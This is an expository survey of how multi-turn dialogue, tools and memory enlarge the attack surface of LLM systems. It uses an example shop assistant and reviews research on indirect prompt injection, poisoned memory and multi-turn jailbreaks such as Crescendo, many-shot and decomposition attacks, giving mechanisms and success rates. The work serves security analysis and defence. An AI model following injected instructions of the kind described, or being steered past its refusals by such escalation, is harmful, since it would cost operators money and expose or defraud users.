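# How dialogue widens the attack surface of systems built on large language models

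## How a dialogue system works and what its attack surface is

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Software companies build on these models in two ways. In single-shot use, an application sends one prompt, gets one reply and carries nothing over to later calls. This is enough for translating a paragraph or labelling an email. A dialogue system runs the model over several turns with a person, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it, and often gives the model tools and a memory. ChatGPT and the chat assistant on a shop's website are both dialogue systems.

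The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can put data into it, get data out of it or cause it to act. A dialogue system usually has more of these points than a system that uses the same model to answer single, separate prompts. Some come from the conversation itself, and others come from features that engineers tend to add to it.

### What the application sends

The model keeps no state between calls, although a chat looks continuous to the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has developers send the full history with every request by default. So when a customer types a third message, the application resends the system prompt (the standing instructions of the operator, the company that runs the service) and the first two messages with their replies,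 along with the new message. Everything the model receives in one call is its context.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also store the conversation record on their own servers, so the application sends only new content. The model's input stays much the same, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. Where the record is stored matters for security because anyone who can alter it can influence every later reply. OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days by default but exempts conversation objects from that limit. Threads in Anthropic's version, which is still in beta, expire five minutes after their last request.

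The application also decides what the history contains, so the history may not be an exact transcript. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request, the application has to cut or summarise it. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning after a final answer but to keep that reasoning while tool calls are under way. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages need not come from the model, since the developer can write them.

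### Notation

Let s be the system prompt, x the input and r the reply. Single-shot use is then

r = f(s, x)

where f includes the random draw by which a model picks its tokens. In a dialogue, with uₜ for the user's message at turn t,

hₜ = (s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ)

rₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, zₜ)

The second line means that the model, π, draws its reply from a distribution that depends on the history hₜ and on zₜ, the rest of the context (tool results, retrieved documents and notes from memory). The notation is adapted from *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey that treats single-turn use as a one-step dialogue. When t = 1 and zₜ is empty, the second formula reduces to the first. An attack that works on a single prompt therefore also works as the opening message of a chat, if the model and system prompt are the same and the operator has added no extra filter.

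The formula also shows what dialogue adds. The first message u₁ stays in every later hₜ until the application cuts it, so one piece of text can affect many replies. The model's own replies also become input. And the next message depends on the last reply, which Li and colleagues write, in slightly different symbols, as uₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, rₜ). They use this dependence to separate interactive tests from static ones, in which the researchers fix the transcript in advance. An attacker who sees a refusal chooses the next message based on it, and a test that replays a fixed script doesn't capture this.

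### Role markers

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, in which the application marks where each message came from. In the harmony format, a special token opens the message, a short header names the role, and another token closes it. OpenAI ranks the five roles for cases of conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message in this format. A tool's result is added to the same sequence as another message, under the tool's name, and the model continues from there.

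The model has learned the ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behaviour, assigns each instruction an authority level that the model "is instructed to prioritize". No separate software checks whether it did. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the typed text as a command. But current language models, he writes, "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

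Measurements support this, though the older ones concern models that few people still use. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of them. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models distinguished system text from user text mainly by how close it was to the beginning of the input, and relied less on the role markers. That shortcut is becoming less reliable, because several current Claude models accept new system instructions in the middle of a conversation, with the same authority as those at the top.

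*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was present. Because the text was the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only the trace of the marker. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and found that the model identified its own reasoning by how it sounded. Passages of that reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In that last case, they scored only 2% as user text.

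The gardening example is a single chat, but the effect also appears in other models and in behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment on forged reasoning comes closer to showing a cause. When Ye and colleagues had the forged text reworded to keep the argument but remove the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

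Models do take instructions about roles into account. In the same study, plain commands hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks in training, which would explain why an unfamiliar attack succeeds much more often. Whether or not they are right, the operator is relying on a tendency that doesn't always hold.

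### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the term "attack surface" informally for Windows, before any of these systems existed. Howard, Pincus and Wing compared seven versions of Windows by listing twenty features that attackers often used and weighting them by expert judgement. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced that judgement with a definition. It defines the attack surface as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩ of entry and exit points (M), channels (C) and untrusted data items (I). An entry point is a piece of code that receives data from outside, whether from a user, a stored file or another system's answer, and an exit point sends data out. Channels are the connections that carry the data, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items persist between runs, and both the system and the attacker can reach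 them, so an attacker can write to a file today that the system reads tomorrow.

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains the corresponding set of B and at least one of them has additional elements. Manadhata and Wing prove that, with everything else equal, every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, and A is open to at least one more. This is because A allows every sequence of actions that B allows, and the additional entry point allows at least one sequence that B does not.

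The theorem is weaker than it sounds because a "potential attack" is any sequence in which data enters or leaves the system, even an honest purchase. The theorem is therefore about opportunities, and Manadhata and Wing stress that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. They also limit the comparison to similar systems, such as two versions of one product.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, call simply counting the items in an attack surface misleading, because a function with full administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than one without. They divide each item's damage potential by the effort needed to access it, then add up the ratios. Their measure leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing.

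### A shop, before and after

Suppose an online shop uses a model to sort its e-mail. Each message goes into its own prompt, and the model returns one of eight labels, such as complaint, return or invoice. The application discards any other output. Anthropic's interface, for example, can restrict a value in the reply to fixed options. The sorter has one entry point, the e-mail, and one exit point, the label. Anyone can write to the entry point, but a choice among eight labels carries at most three bits, so the worst a hostile e-mail can do is cause a wrong label and whatever the staff do because of it.

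The shop then uses the same model for an assistant on its website. The assistant chats with customers, searches product reviews, looks up orders, issues refunds and keeps notes on customers for their next visit.

| Connection | What comes in | Who can write it | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sorter:* mailbox | one e-mail | anyone | one of eight labels |
| *Assistant:* chat | the new message | the customer | a reply in free text |
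| History | earlier messages and replies | the customer, the model, anyone with access to the store | the latest turn, for storage |
| Reviews | review text | anyone who posts a review | a search query |
| Orders | an order record, with its gift note | the shop, the customer who ordered | a lookup request |
| Refunds | a confirmation or an error | the shop's payment service | a refund request with an amount |
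| Memory | notes from earlier visits | the model, on the basis of whatever it had read | a new note |

That makes six entry points and six exit points, compared with one of each. The numbers match because every tool and store works in both directions. A tool call, for example, sends arguments out and brings a result back. The unit here is a connection to the model, whereas Manadhata and Wing count functions in the source code, so a finer count of the same shop would give larger numbers. The count leaves out the system prompt, which only the operator can write.

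Under this definition, the assistant alone does not have a larger attack surface than the sorter, because it has no mailbox and so its sets do not contain all of the sorter's. But a shop that adds the assistant while still running the sorter does have a larger attack surface than before.

*LLMs in Applications*, a guide by the security testing firm Include Security, reaches much the same inventory of the attack surface by asking what the model can access. If a user can talk to the model and the model can access a function, developers should assume that the user can access it too. The guide's example is a support chatbot that can reset security tokens, with a system prompt that allows users to reset only their own. A user called Eve asks for Bob's token, and the chatbot refuses. She rewords the request so that it seems to come from Bob, and gets the token. The example is invented, but relying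 on a system prompt alone to restrict access to the reset function is a real design error.

The weights affect the measured attack surface more than the number of points does. The review search and the refund request each count as one exit point, but only the refund request moves money. Aalto University's *Attacking LLM Systems*, part of a course for software engineers, explains that a read-only search tool is much safer than one that can change or delete records.

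### Who attacks whom

The most obvious attacker is the customer in the chat, who writes messages, reads each reply and tries again. In the shop, this might be someone after a refund they are not owed or another customer's address. A second kind of attacker doesn't use the chat, but posts a product review containing instructions and waits for the assistant to retrieve it while helping somebody else. A third kind tampers with traffic or storage to change the saved history or the memory notes. This usually takes access that the other two do not need, but if the shop keeps the history in the customer's browser, any customer can change their own.

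The victims vary as well. A false refund costs the shop money. A leaked order record harms a customer who may not be online at the time. When a planted review leads the assistant to recommend a fraudulent website, the victim is the user, and the attacker is not part of the conversation. A user who gets the model to help with something dangerous, and then does it, can also harm people outside the system.

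A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its rules forbid. In prompt injection, the model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from the user or the operator. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as the review. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, distinguished the two in a post called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as saying that injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. A model with no system prompt can still be jailbroken, but it has no trusted prompt for an attacker to inject text into.

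The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some attacks are also both, as when a user disguises a message as the operator's instructions to get forbidden content. The distinction is still useful for identifying who needs protecting. A model facing a jailbreak has to resist its own user, whereas a model facing indirect injection has to keep serving its user while someone else interferes.

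### Turns, tools and trust

The assistant differs from the sorter in three ways: it takes many turns, it has tools, and a person reads what it writes and may trust it. Tools here include both reading outside content and acting on other systems. Products tend to combine all three, but each can occur alone, so a weakness in such a product need not come from dialogue itself.

A system can have multiple turns without tools or trust, and it can have either of those without multiple turns. A researcher's script that questions a bare model over twenty messages involves a history and an attacker who adapts, but no tool to misuse and no reader to deceive. If the sorter has permission to issue refunds, a single e-mail can cost the shop money without any conversation. If a clerk reads a one-line summary of each complaint and pays whatever it recommends, one misleading line is enough to cause a wrong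 payment.

Indirect injection becomes possible as soon as a model reads text written by a stranger. Chat adds nothing to this weakness, although it is the one most often misattributed to dialogue. If the shop has the model summarise each incoming e-mail in a single call, the application pastes the e-mail into the prompt, and instructions in the e-mail can change the summary. This requires no second turn or tool call. The same is true of David C's own example, in which a recruiter's system scores CVs one at a time and a candidate hides an instruction in theirs.

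In the table, three of the assistant's connections (reviews, orders and refunds) come from tools, and one, the history, comes from turns. Memory is closest to turns because it also carries text from one call to the next, but across a longer gap. Trust has no row because it adds no entry or exit point. Customers use the same connection whether or not they trust the assistant, but a reply can do more damage if they do. Turns add only the history row, but they also reduce the attacker's effort because each reply shows what to try next.

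Attributing a weakness to dialogue requires holding the model, tools and outside content fixed and changing only the number of turns. If a customer can talk the assistant into a refund over ten messages but not in one, the weakness comes from the extra turns. A refund triggered by a planted review on the first message doesn't depend on them. Some attacks need both multiple turns and tools. For example, the assistant may retrieve a hostile review at turn 2 but not act on its instruction until turn 9, when the customer asks about a refund and the review is still in the context. Measuring the combined effect requires four success rates: with neither multiple turns nor tools, with multiple turns only, with tools only, and with both. If the increase with both exceeds the sum of the two separate increases, the excess is due to the combination.

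## Input, processing and output: the interaction chain

The interaction chain is the path of an exchange through input, processing and output, and the output of one call can return as input to a later one. The chain shows the order in which an attacker uses the entry and exit points, which a list of them leaves out. In the online shop, a review containing malicious instructions costs money only if the assistant retrieves it, the model follows the instructions and the refund tool issues a payment.

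The input stage covers everything that goes into the model's context and the code that joins it together, and it ends when the model receives that context. Attackers have the most control at this stage, through the chat, the reviews and sometimes the connection or the storage. As a result, hostile text gets into the context or genuine text never arrives.

In the processing stage, the model turns that context into a reply or a tool call. Few attackers can alter the model itself, because that requires something like poisoning its training data or tampering with a copy of it. The rest can influence it only through the context. As a result, the model may follow the wrong person's instruction, choose the wrong tool, repeat private data or use a lot of computing time on one request.

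The output stage begins when the application acts on what the model wrote, by showing the reply, running a tool call or storing a note. An attacker in the chat sees the reply, while one outside the conversation may control a destination in the output, such as a linked website. Most of the damage happens at this stage, because this is when the application transfers money and discloses private data.

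### Frameworks that follow the message

*Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants* (Ye and Li, 2020) surveys attacks on assistants such as Siri by following a message through four modules. The user talks to the client module, and the communication module carries the message to the response generation module, which interprets it and produces a reply. The database module stores the history and the user's preferences. *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (2023) describes nearly the same four modules, and *Taxonomy of AISecOps Threat Modeling for Cloud Based Medical Chatbots* (2023) applies them to medicine.

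Some of the attacks in the 2020 survey already depended on conversation. Honeybot, a program that secretly sits between two people who are chatting, first gets them talking about a topic such as favourite films. It inserts malicious links only later, when a link no longer looks out of place. Ye and Li classify this attack under the communication module, where the attacker operates, although the harm comes when somebody trusts the link. They end by calling for research on attacks that span several modules.

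*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether they target the user, the model or a third party. It considers only attackers who work through prompts and replies, and leaves out break-ins to the servers, backdoors from training and direct edits to the model. It also sorts attacks by which of the three traditional properties of information security they threaten, namely confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (whether it stays accurate and complete) and availability (whether people can use the service when they need it). For example, eavesdropping on a chat attacks the user's confidentiality, and a prompt that ties up the model with heavy computation attacks the model's availability.

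Sorting by target separates cases in which the model receives identical input. In one of their examples, an attacker intercepts a lawyer's request for relevant precedents and changes it into a request for fictional ones. The model receives an ordinary prompt and follows it, and the lawyer is the victim.

Indirect prompt injection fits this scheme badly. Derner and colleagues class prompt injection as an attack on the model, and they write that attacks on the user depend on unauthorised access to the link between user and model. But a planted review that sends a customer to a fraudulent website harms the user without any such access. They also say little about dialogue beyond noting that injection is easier in persistent or "rolling" sessions, where successive prompts can gradually steer the model.

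*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns to dividing the system into modules, but includes the language model as one of them. The four modules are input, language model, toolchain and output, and the paper divides their 12 risks into 44 narrower topics. The main benefit is that developers can trace one failure to causes in several modules. In one example, a privacy leak is traced to an adversarial prompt, to private data that the model absorbed in training, and to a vulnerable tool. The developer then has three things to repair, and a better prompt filter would address only the first. A prompt filter would not have prevented a real case that the paper mentions, in which ChatGPT exposed users' chat histories because of a flaw in a software library for Redis, a database program.

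Their toolchain module is very broad, though, covering web search, the Python interpreter and the graphics processors on which developers train models. A hostile search result works only if the model reads it, whereas an attacker can exploit a flaw in the interpreter without the model reading anything. Cui and colleagues also file multi-step jailbreaks under input, although these attacks lead the model towards forbidden content over several exchanges and so also depend on its earlier replies.

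Of these frameworks, only *ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how models fail at each stage. It tested whether a model with tools refused harmful requests (input), chose the right tool (execution) and detected when a tool returned something harmful or wrong (output). It ran 440 test cases on 11 models, all now long out of date.

GPT-4 failed to refuse 64% of plainly harmful requests when it had tools. Under one jailbreak, GPT-3.5-turbo's failure rate rose from 13% without tools to 100% with them. At the execution stage, the models chose the wrong tool in 95% of cases on average when researchers swapped the names of some tools but left their functions unchanged. At the output stage, models passed on harmful text from a tool in 91% of cases.

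*ToolSword* provides a comparison for that last number. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 to repeat harmful sentences, it did so 87% of the time, against 100% when the text came from a tool. So most of this failure probably has little to do with tools. They also acknowledge that they tested each stage separately. Multiplying the rates would not give the success rate of a whole attack, because a model that has already accepted a harmful request may behave differently at the next stage.

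Frameworks also use the same stage names for different things. In *ToolSword*, the output stage starts when a tool returns a result, which is new input in the interaction chain. Cui and colleagues use "output" to mean the finished text on its way to the user.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain more finely for agents, systems in which a model plans and acts through tools. Its loop has eight stages. Perception and retrieval correspond to input, and reasoning, planning and action selection to processing. Execution carries out the action, observation reads the result back in, and reflection lets the agent check its own work before it reasons again. Across the 274 papers reviewed, most attacks target reasoning and action selection, and the fewest target reflection. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, and real attackers may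 favor other stages. The survey defines the attack surface as the channels through which an attacker can reach an agent, so it leaves out the exit points that Manadhata and Wing count.

### The chain is a loop

These stages overlap because replies and tool results go into later contexts. If the assistant reads a hostile review and stores a false note because of it, the note is output in one call and input in another, so assigning the attack to either stage would be arbitrary.

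We can describe each attack by where the attacker's content first enters the system and where the harm occurs, noting the turn or visit for both. The content can go around the loop any number of times in between. The last column of the table gives the closest category in one of the frameworks.

| Exposure | Where it enters | Where harm occurs | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak over several turns | input: chat | output: a forbidden reply | Cui and colleagues: input |
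| Indirect prompt injection | input: a retrieved review | output: a reply or tool call | Derner and colleagues: model, integrity |
| Request altered on its way to the model | input: the connection | output: a misleading reply | Derner and colleagues: user, integrity |
| Wrong or harmful tool result | input: a tool | output: a reply that repeats it | *ToolSword*: output |
| Poisoned memory | input: a review, on an earlier visit | output: a reply or tool call, on a later visit | Ye and Li: database |
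| Prompt that needs heavy computation | input: chat | processing: a slow service for everyone | Derner and colleagues: model, availability |
| Backdoor in the model | processing: training, before any chat | output: a reply, once a trigger appears | Cui and colleagues: language model |
| Reply altered on its way to the user | output: the connection | output: what the user reads | Derner and colleagues: user, integrity |

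Most of the rows begin at input and end at output, so a label that names only one stage leaves out much of the attack. Poisoned memory is the clearest example. Suppose a customer, Ann, asks a shop's assistant about a kettle. The assistant retrieves a review containing malicious instructions and writes a note in Ann's file that her refunds should go through a certain website. Ann gets a normal answer about the kettle. A month later she asks for a refund, the application loads the note, and the assistant sends her to the fraudulent site.

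Under the rule, the attack enters through the reviews on Ann's first visit and causes harm in a reply on her second. An investigator who looks only at the second visit finds an innocent customer and a bad note. Protecting both Ann and the next customer requires deleting the note from her file as well as the review.

Recording the two places separately also prevents a common misreading of attack rates. A success rate is hard to interpret unless researchers specify whether they counted initial compromises or completed attacks. Shahriar and colleagues report that MINJA, a memory attack that requires only ordinary queries, planted its records in 98.2% of attempts but reached its goal in 76.8% on average. The gap was much larger in WASP, a test of web agents that they also cover, where simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but the agents completed the attacker's whole task in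 at most 17%.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They work backwards from three attacker goals (interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access) and draw an attack-defence tree for each. The goal is at the root, and the branches show the steps that could lead to it, with defences attached to the steps they make harder. Every path has preconditions that give the attacker a foothold and an execution step that uses it. For prompt injection, the foothold could be a stolen account, an infected device, a stolen API key, an intercepted connection or a malicious user's own access.

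They then score how easy each step is with CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The factors are how close the attacker has to get (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether it needs a legitimate user to do something (UI). A higher E means an easier step. Where several preconditions would do, the attacker takes the easiest, so their combined score is the maximum. A sequence is only as easy as its hardest step, so a path scores the minimum:

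E(path) = min(max E(preconditions), E(execution))

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's worked example, two alternative preconditions score 2.8 and 1.6 and the execution step scores 2.1, so the path scores 2.1. They add the severity of the harm only once, at the root, where 3.6 for impact brings the total to 5.7 out of 10. Shared steps, such as a stolen account, can then appear under several goals without double-counting the damage.

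The trees show where one defence would block several paths, but the scores suit dialogue less well. They come from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step, not from attacks on a running assistant. A path scores the same as its hardest step, so ten easy steps look as easy as one. Nagaraja and Bahsi also adjust the execution step to take on the complexity of the majority of its preconditions, which can distort its score. If the operator makes accounts and keys harder to steal, the score for prompt injection can fall even though the attack is no harder for a malicious user who types the injection into their own chat.

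### Every turn is still one model call

Another objection is that the chain is unnecessary because a dialogue is only a series of single calls and so adds no new weakness to the model. Each reply depends only on the context of its own call. If a customer talks the assistant into an improper refund at turn 10, anyone who sends the same context in one call has the same chance of getting the refund.

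Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) base a test method on this argument in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. A "threat snapshot" freezes an agent just before one model call. It contains the full, clean context, a function that inserts the attack, and another that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. One of their examples is a coding assistant that reads a file of project rules in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to add a malicious package. Instead of running the whole assistant, the tester can run only the call in which the model reads the file and check whether the package appears in the code.

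Their benchmark has ten such situations, each at three levels of protection, and draws on 194,331 different attacks that people wrote in an online game. Among the 34 models they tested, reasoning made models more secure, while size did not correlate with security. Testing single calls makes this comparison practical, because every model faces the same attacks in the same contexts.

Bazinska and colleagues argue that the method extends to attacks over many turns. Because each call to the model includes all the information the model uses, a tester can split such an attack into a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. They limited their benchmark to single steps to cover more kinds of threat.

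The argument about the model is correct, but it leaves out how the conversation got to that state. In a snapshot, the researchers choose the context, whereas in a dialogue the attacker adapts to each reply. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and each message has a 50% chance of getting the reply that the attacker needs. A fixed script of three messages works 12.5% of the time. Running it five times, with 15 messages in all, succeeds at least once with probability

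1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁵ ≈ 49%

An attacker who reads the replies can repeat only the step that failed. With up to five tries per step, which is again at most 15 messages, the probability is

(1 − 0.5⁵)³ ≈ 91%

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed one leaves no trace, as when a chat lets users edit and resend a message. The model is equally weak at every step in both cases. Even if three snapshot tests measured each 50% correctly, the operator would underestimate the risk without considering how the attacker moves between steps.

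The choice of path also determines which contexts an attacker can reach. A customer writes only their own messages, and the model writes the assistant's replies. Some contexts in which the model would give in to an attack may therefore be reachable only through a conversation that first draws out the right replies, and not through a single prompt. A model can score well on average in contexts that researchers picked and still fail in one that an attacker can find.

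Scoring outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several. Derner and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a model to reveal sensitive information about a company's key people, has it write a phishing e-mail to one of them, and then breaks into the company. The attacker could make the two requests in separate conversations, so that no single context contains the whole plan.

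The number of turns affects the model only through what those turns leave in the context. An attacker who can forge the history may reach the same state in one call. If the model behaved safely in every context an attacker could reach, extra turns would not help anyone get a forbidden reply. After an incident, an operator who has saved the full context of every call can therefore replay the one that went wrong, removing one passage at a time to find which passage led to the failure.

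## How refusals weaken over a conversation

A model that refuses a request at the start of a chat may grant it twenty messages later. Researchers call attacks that exploit this "multi-turn jailbreaks", a term that covers three mechanisms that often occur together. The attacker gets more tries, learns from each reply what to change in the next message, and builds up a context of earlier messages and replies that can itself change what the model does next. Only the third mechanism requires the model to see the earlier conversation. An attacker can get repeated tries and feedback from any system that shows its answers and accepts another request, even if it handles each request separately.

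### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 3% and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The model is as likely to refuse the fifth try as the first, so its refusals have not weakened.

In practice, extra tries usually gain less than this, because a request that failed once is more likely than average to fail again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability, θ. Tries are then independent only for the same request, and the share of requests on which at least one of n tries succeeds is

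1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over all requests. This can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average θ. Suppose one request in ten gets through 30% of the time and the other nine never do. The average is still 3%, but five tries succeed on 8% of requests instead of 14%. Fifty tries succeed on 10% instead of 78%, because no number of tries helps with the other nine.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports this pattern for attacks that try thousands of random variations of each prompt. The easy prompts succeed early, and eventually the hardest prompt in the set determines how fast the remaining refusals disappear. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter counting rule, under which an attack counts only if every try succeeds. More tries then lower the success rate, and the request with a 30% chance per try would succeed on all five tries only 0.2% of the time.

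Attempts within one chat are also linked because the model's input includes its earlier refusals. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), compared a direct request with simple persistence, in which the attacker repeats a refused request with minor rewording. Persistence raised the success rate from 12% to 18% on GPT-4o and from 34% to 37% on Llama-3. If attempts were independent, a single extra one would have raised the Llama-3 rate to 56%.

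The number of tries greatly affects published results, because many automated attacks restart or change approach when they fail. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks under their original rules, with up to 50 exchanges, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. On GPT-4o, the success rate of one attack, ActorBreaker, fell from 65% to 31%. Crescendo, which relies more on a gradual conversation, did about as well under the tighter limits.

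### Feedback

A refusal often shows the attacker why the model refused. PAIR, an early automated attack, uses this information in a loop in which one model acts as the attacker, reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that PAIR needs about twenty queries. The target doesn't need to remember the failed attempts, because the attacker can keep its own record of them and send each new prompt in a fresh chat.

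The online shop's e-mail sorter gives an outsider almost no feedback, because the label goes to the staff. The shop's assistant gives some feedback in every reply, even if the shop wipes the conversation history after each message.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which several models plan, write and check the messages. All three had the same number of turns and retries. On GPT-4o, a version that followed a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests, one that adapted its choices to the replies succeeded on 64%, and the full team of agents succeeded on 82%. On Gemini-3.1-Flash, the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%. The stronger versions also had more planning resources, so the comparison does not show that feedback caused the whole gain.

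A more direct way to separate feedback from accumulated context is to take away the history after the attack has succeeded. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted the attacker's earliest messages from successful attacks. They then sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that still works:

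H = min{k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the original attack's score, ṽₖ is the score with only the last k messages, and ε is a small allowance. If H equals the full number of messages, the attack needed the whole conversation. If H = 1, the last message alone would have worked.

Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the horizon (the shortest run of final messages that still worked when replayed) averaged 51% of the messages. For two-turn attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's successes and 64% of those by TROJail, which uses a specially trained attacker model. The attacker may have needed the deleted messages to find out what to ask, but the attack worked on the target without them. The measure is probably too low, because it uses the shortest successful replay, which may have succeeded through a lucky reply. Even so, much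 of what looks like gradual persuasion seems to be the attacker searching for a request that works.

### What the earlier turns do

The best-known attack that depends on earlier messages being in the context is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user opens with an innocuous question on a related topic and escalates in small steps that build on what the model has just written, hardly mentioning the actual goal. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that models with no history or a short context window resist Crescendo better, because the attack needs the earlier turns.

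Another approach splits a forbidden goal into parts that look harmless alone. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) divided 520 harmful questions into milder ones, usually two or three each, and asked them over successive turns, with the last turn drawing on the earlier answers. When GPT-4 was both the target and the judge, it rated about 39% of the conversations as harmful. The share fell to 10% when Zhou and colleagues put the same milder questions into one message, so the milder wording alone does not explain the result. The result depends heavily on the judge, since Llama Guard, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, flagged fewer than 9% of the same multi-turn conversations. The models tested are also long out of date, although *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that sequences of individually benign prompts still work as attacks.

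A model that has accepted earlier requests can also become more likely to accept later ones. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on cybersecurity requests, with fabricated earlier replies in the conversation history. Fabricating replies is itself an attack, but here it let the researchers control the model's earlier replies while keeping the final request the same. With histories of equal length, models complied 25.6 percentage points more often after accepting an unrelated request than after refusing one. Accepting a related request added another 9.4 points.

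Precedent can therefore protect a system as well as weaken it. In the same experiments, compared with asking with no history, earlier refusals changed the models' behaviour more than earlier acceptances did. The refusals had little effect on plainly benign requests, which the models still helped with in 397 of 400 cases.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds a similar influence in real conversations with models. Its method replays the user's messages but alters the assistant's earlier replies, and the outcomes change by more than the shorter context can explain. The conversations were about ordinary tasks, so the results support the general point about precedent but don't measure refusals.

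Many-shot jailbreaking takes precedent to an extreme. The attacker fills a long context with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Anil and colleagues discovered this in models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that it follows a power law:

−log P(harmful reply | n examples) ≈ C · n^(−α)

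The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely, and C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left side, so a reply with a 1% chance after one example has a 10% chance after four and a 32% chance after sixteen.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B. *Compromesso!* (2024) repeated the attack in Italian and found that more examples generally led to more unsafe replies in every model, again with diminishing returns.

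An attacker can put all these examples into one prompt, so many-shot jailbreaking does not strictly need a dialogue. But a chat in which the model has already given several forbidden answers contains the same kind of examples, written by the model itself.

Newer models resist these attacks better, but how much better depends on the model. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo succeeded on 74% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 24% of those to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Wei and colleagues gave X-Teaming five turns against more recent models. It succeeded on 14% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 47% to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rates for commercial models may reflect the company's separate filters as well as the model itself.

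### Classifying attacks by how they organise intent

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort 45 published attacks into four categories by how the attacker arranges a harmful goal across an interaction. An attack can belong to more than one category. The table adds the mechanism each category mainly relies on.

| Category | What the attacker arranges | Main mechanism | Where the intent becomes visible |
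|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | the content and order of messages in one chat | accumulated context | the whole chat |
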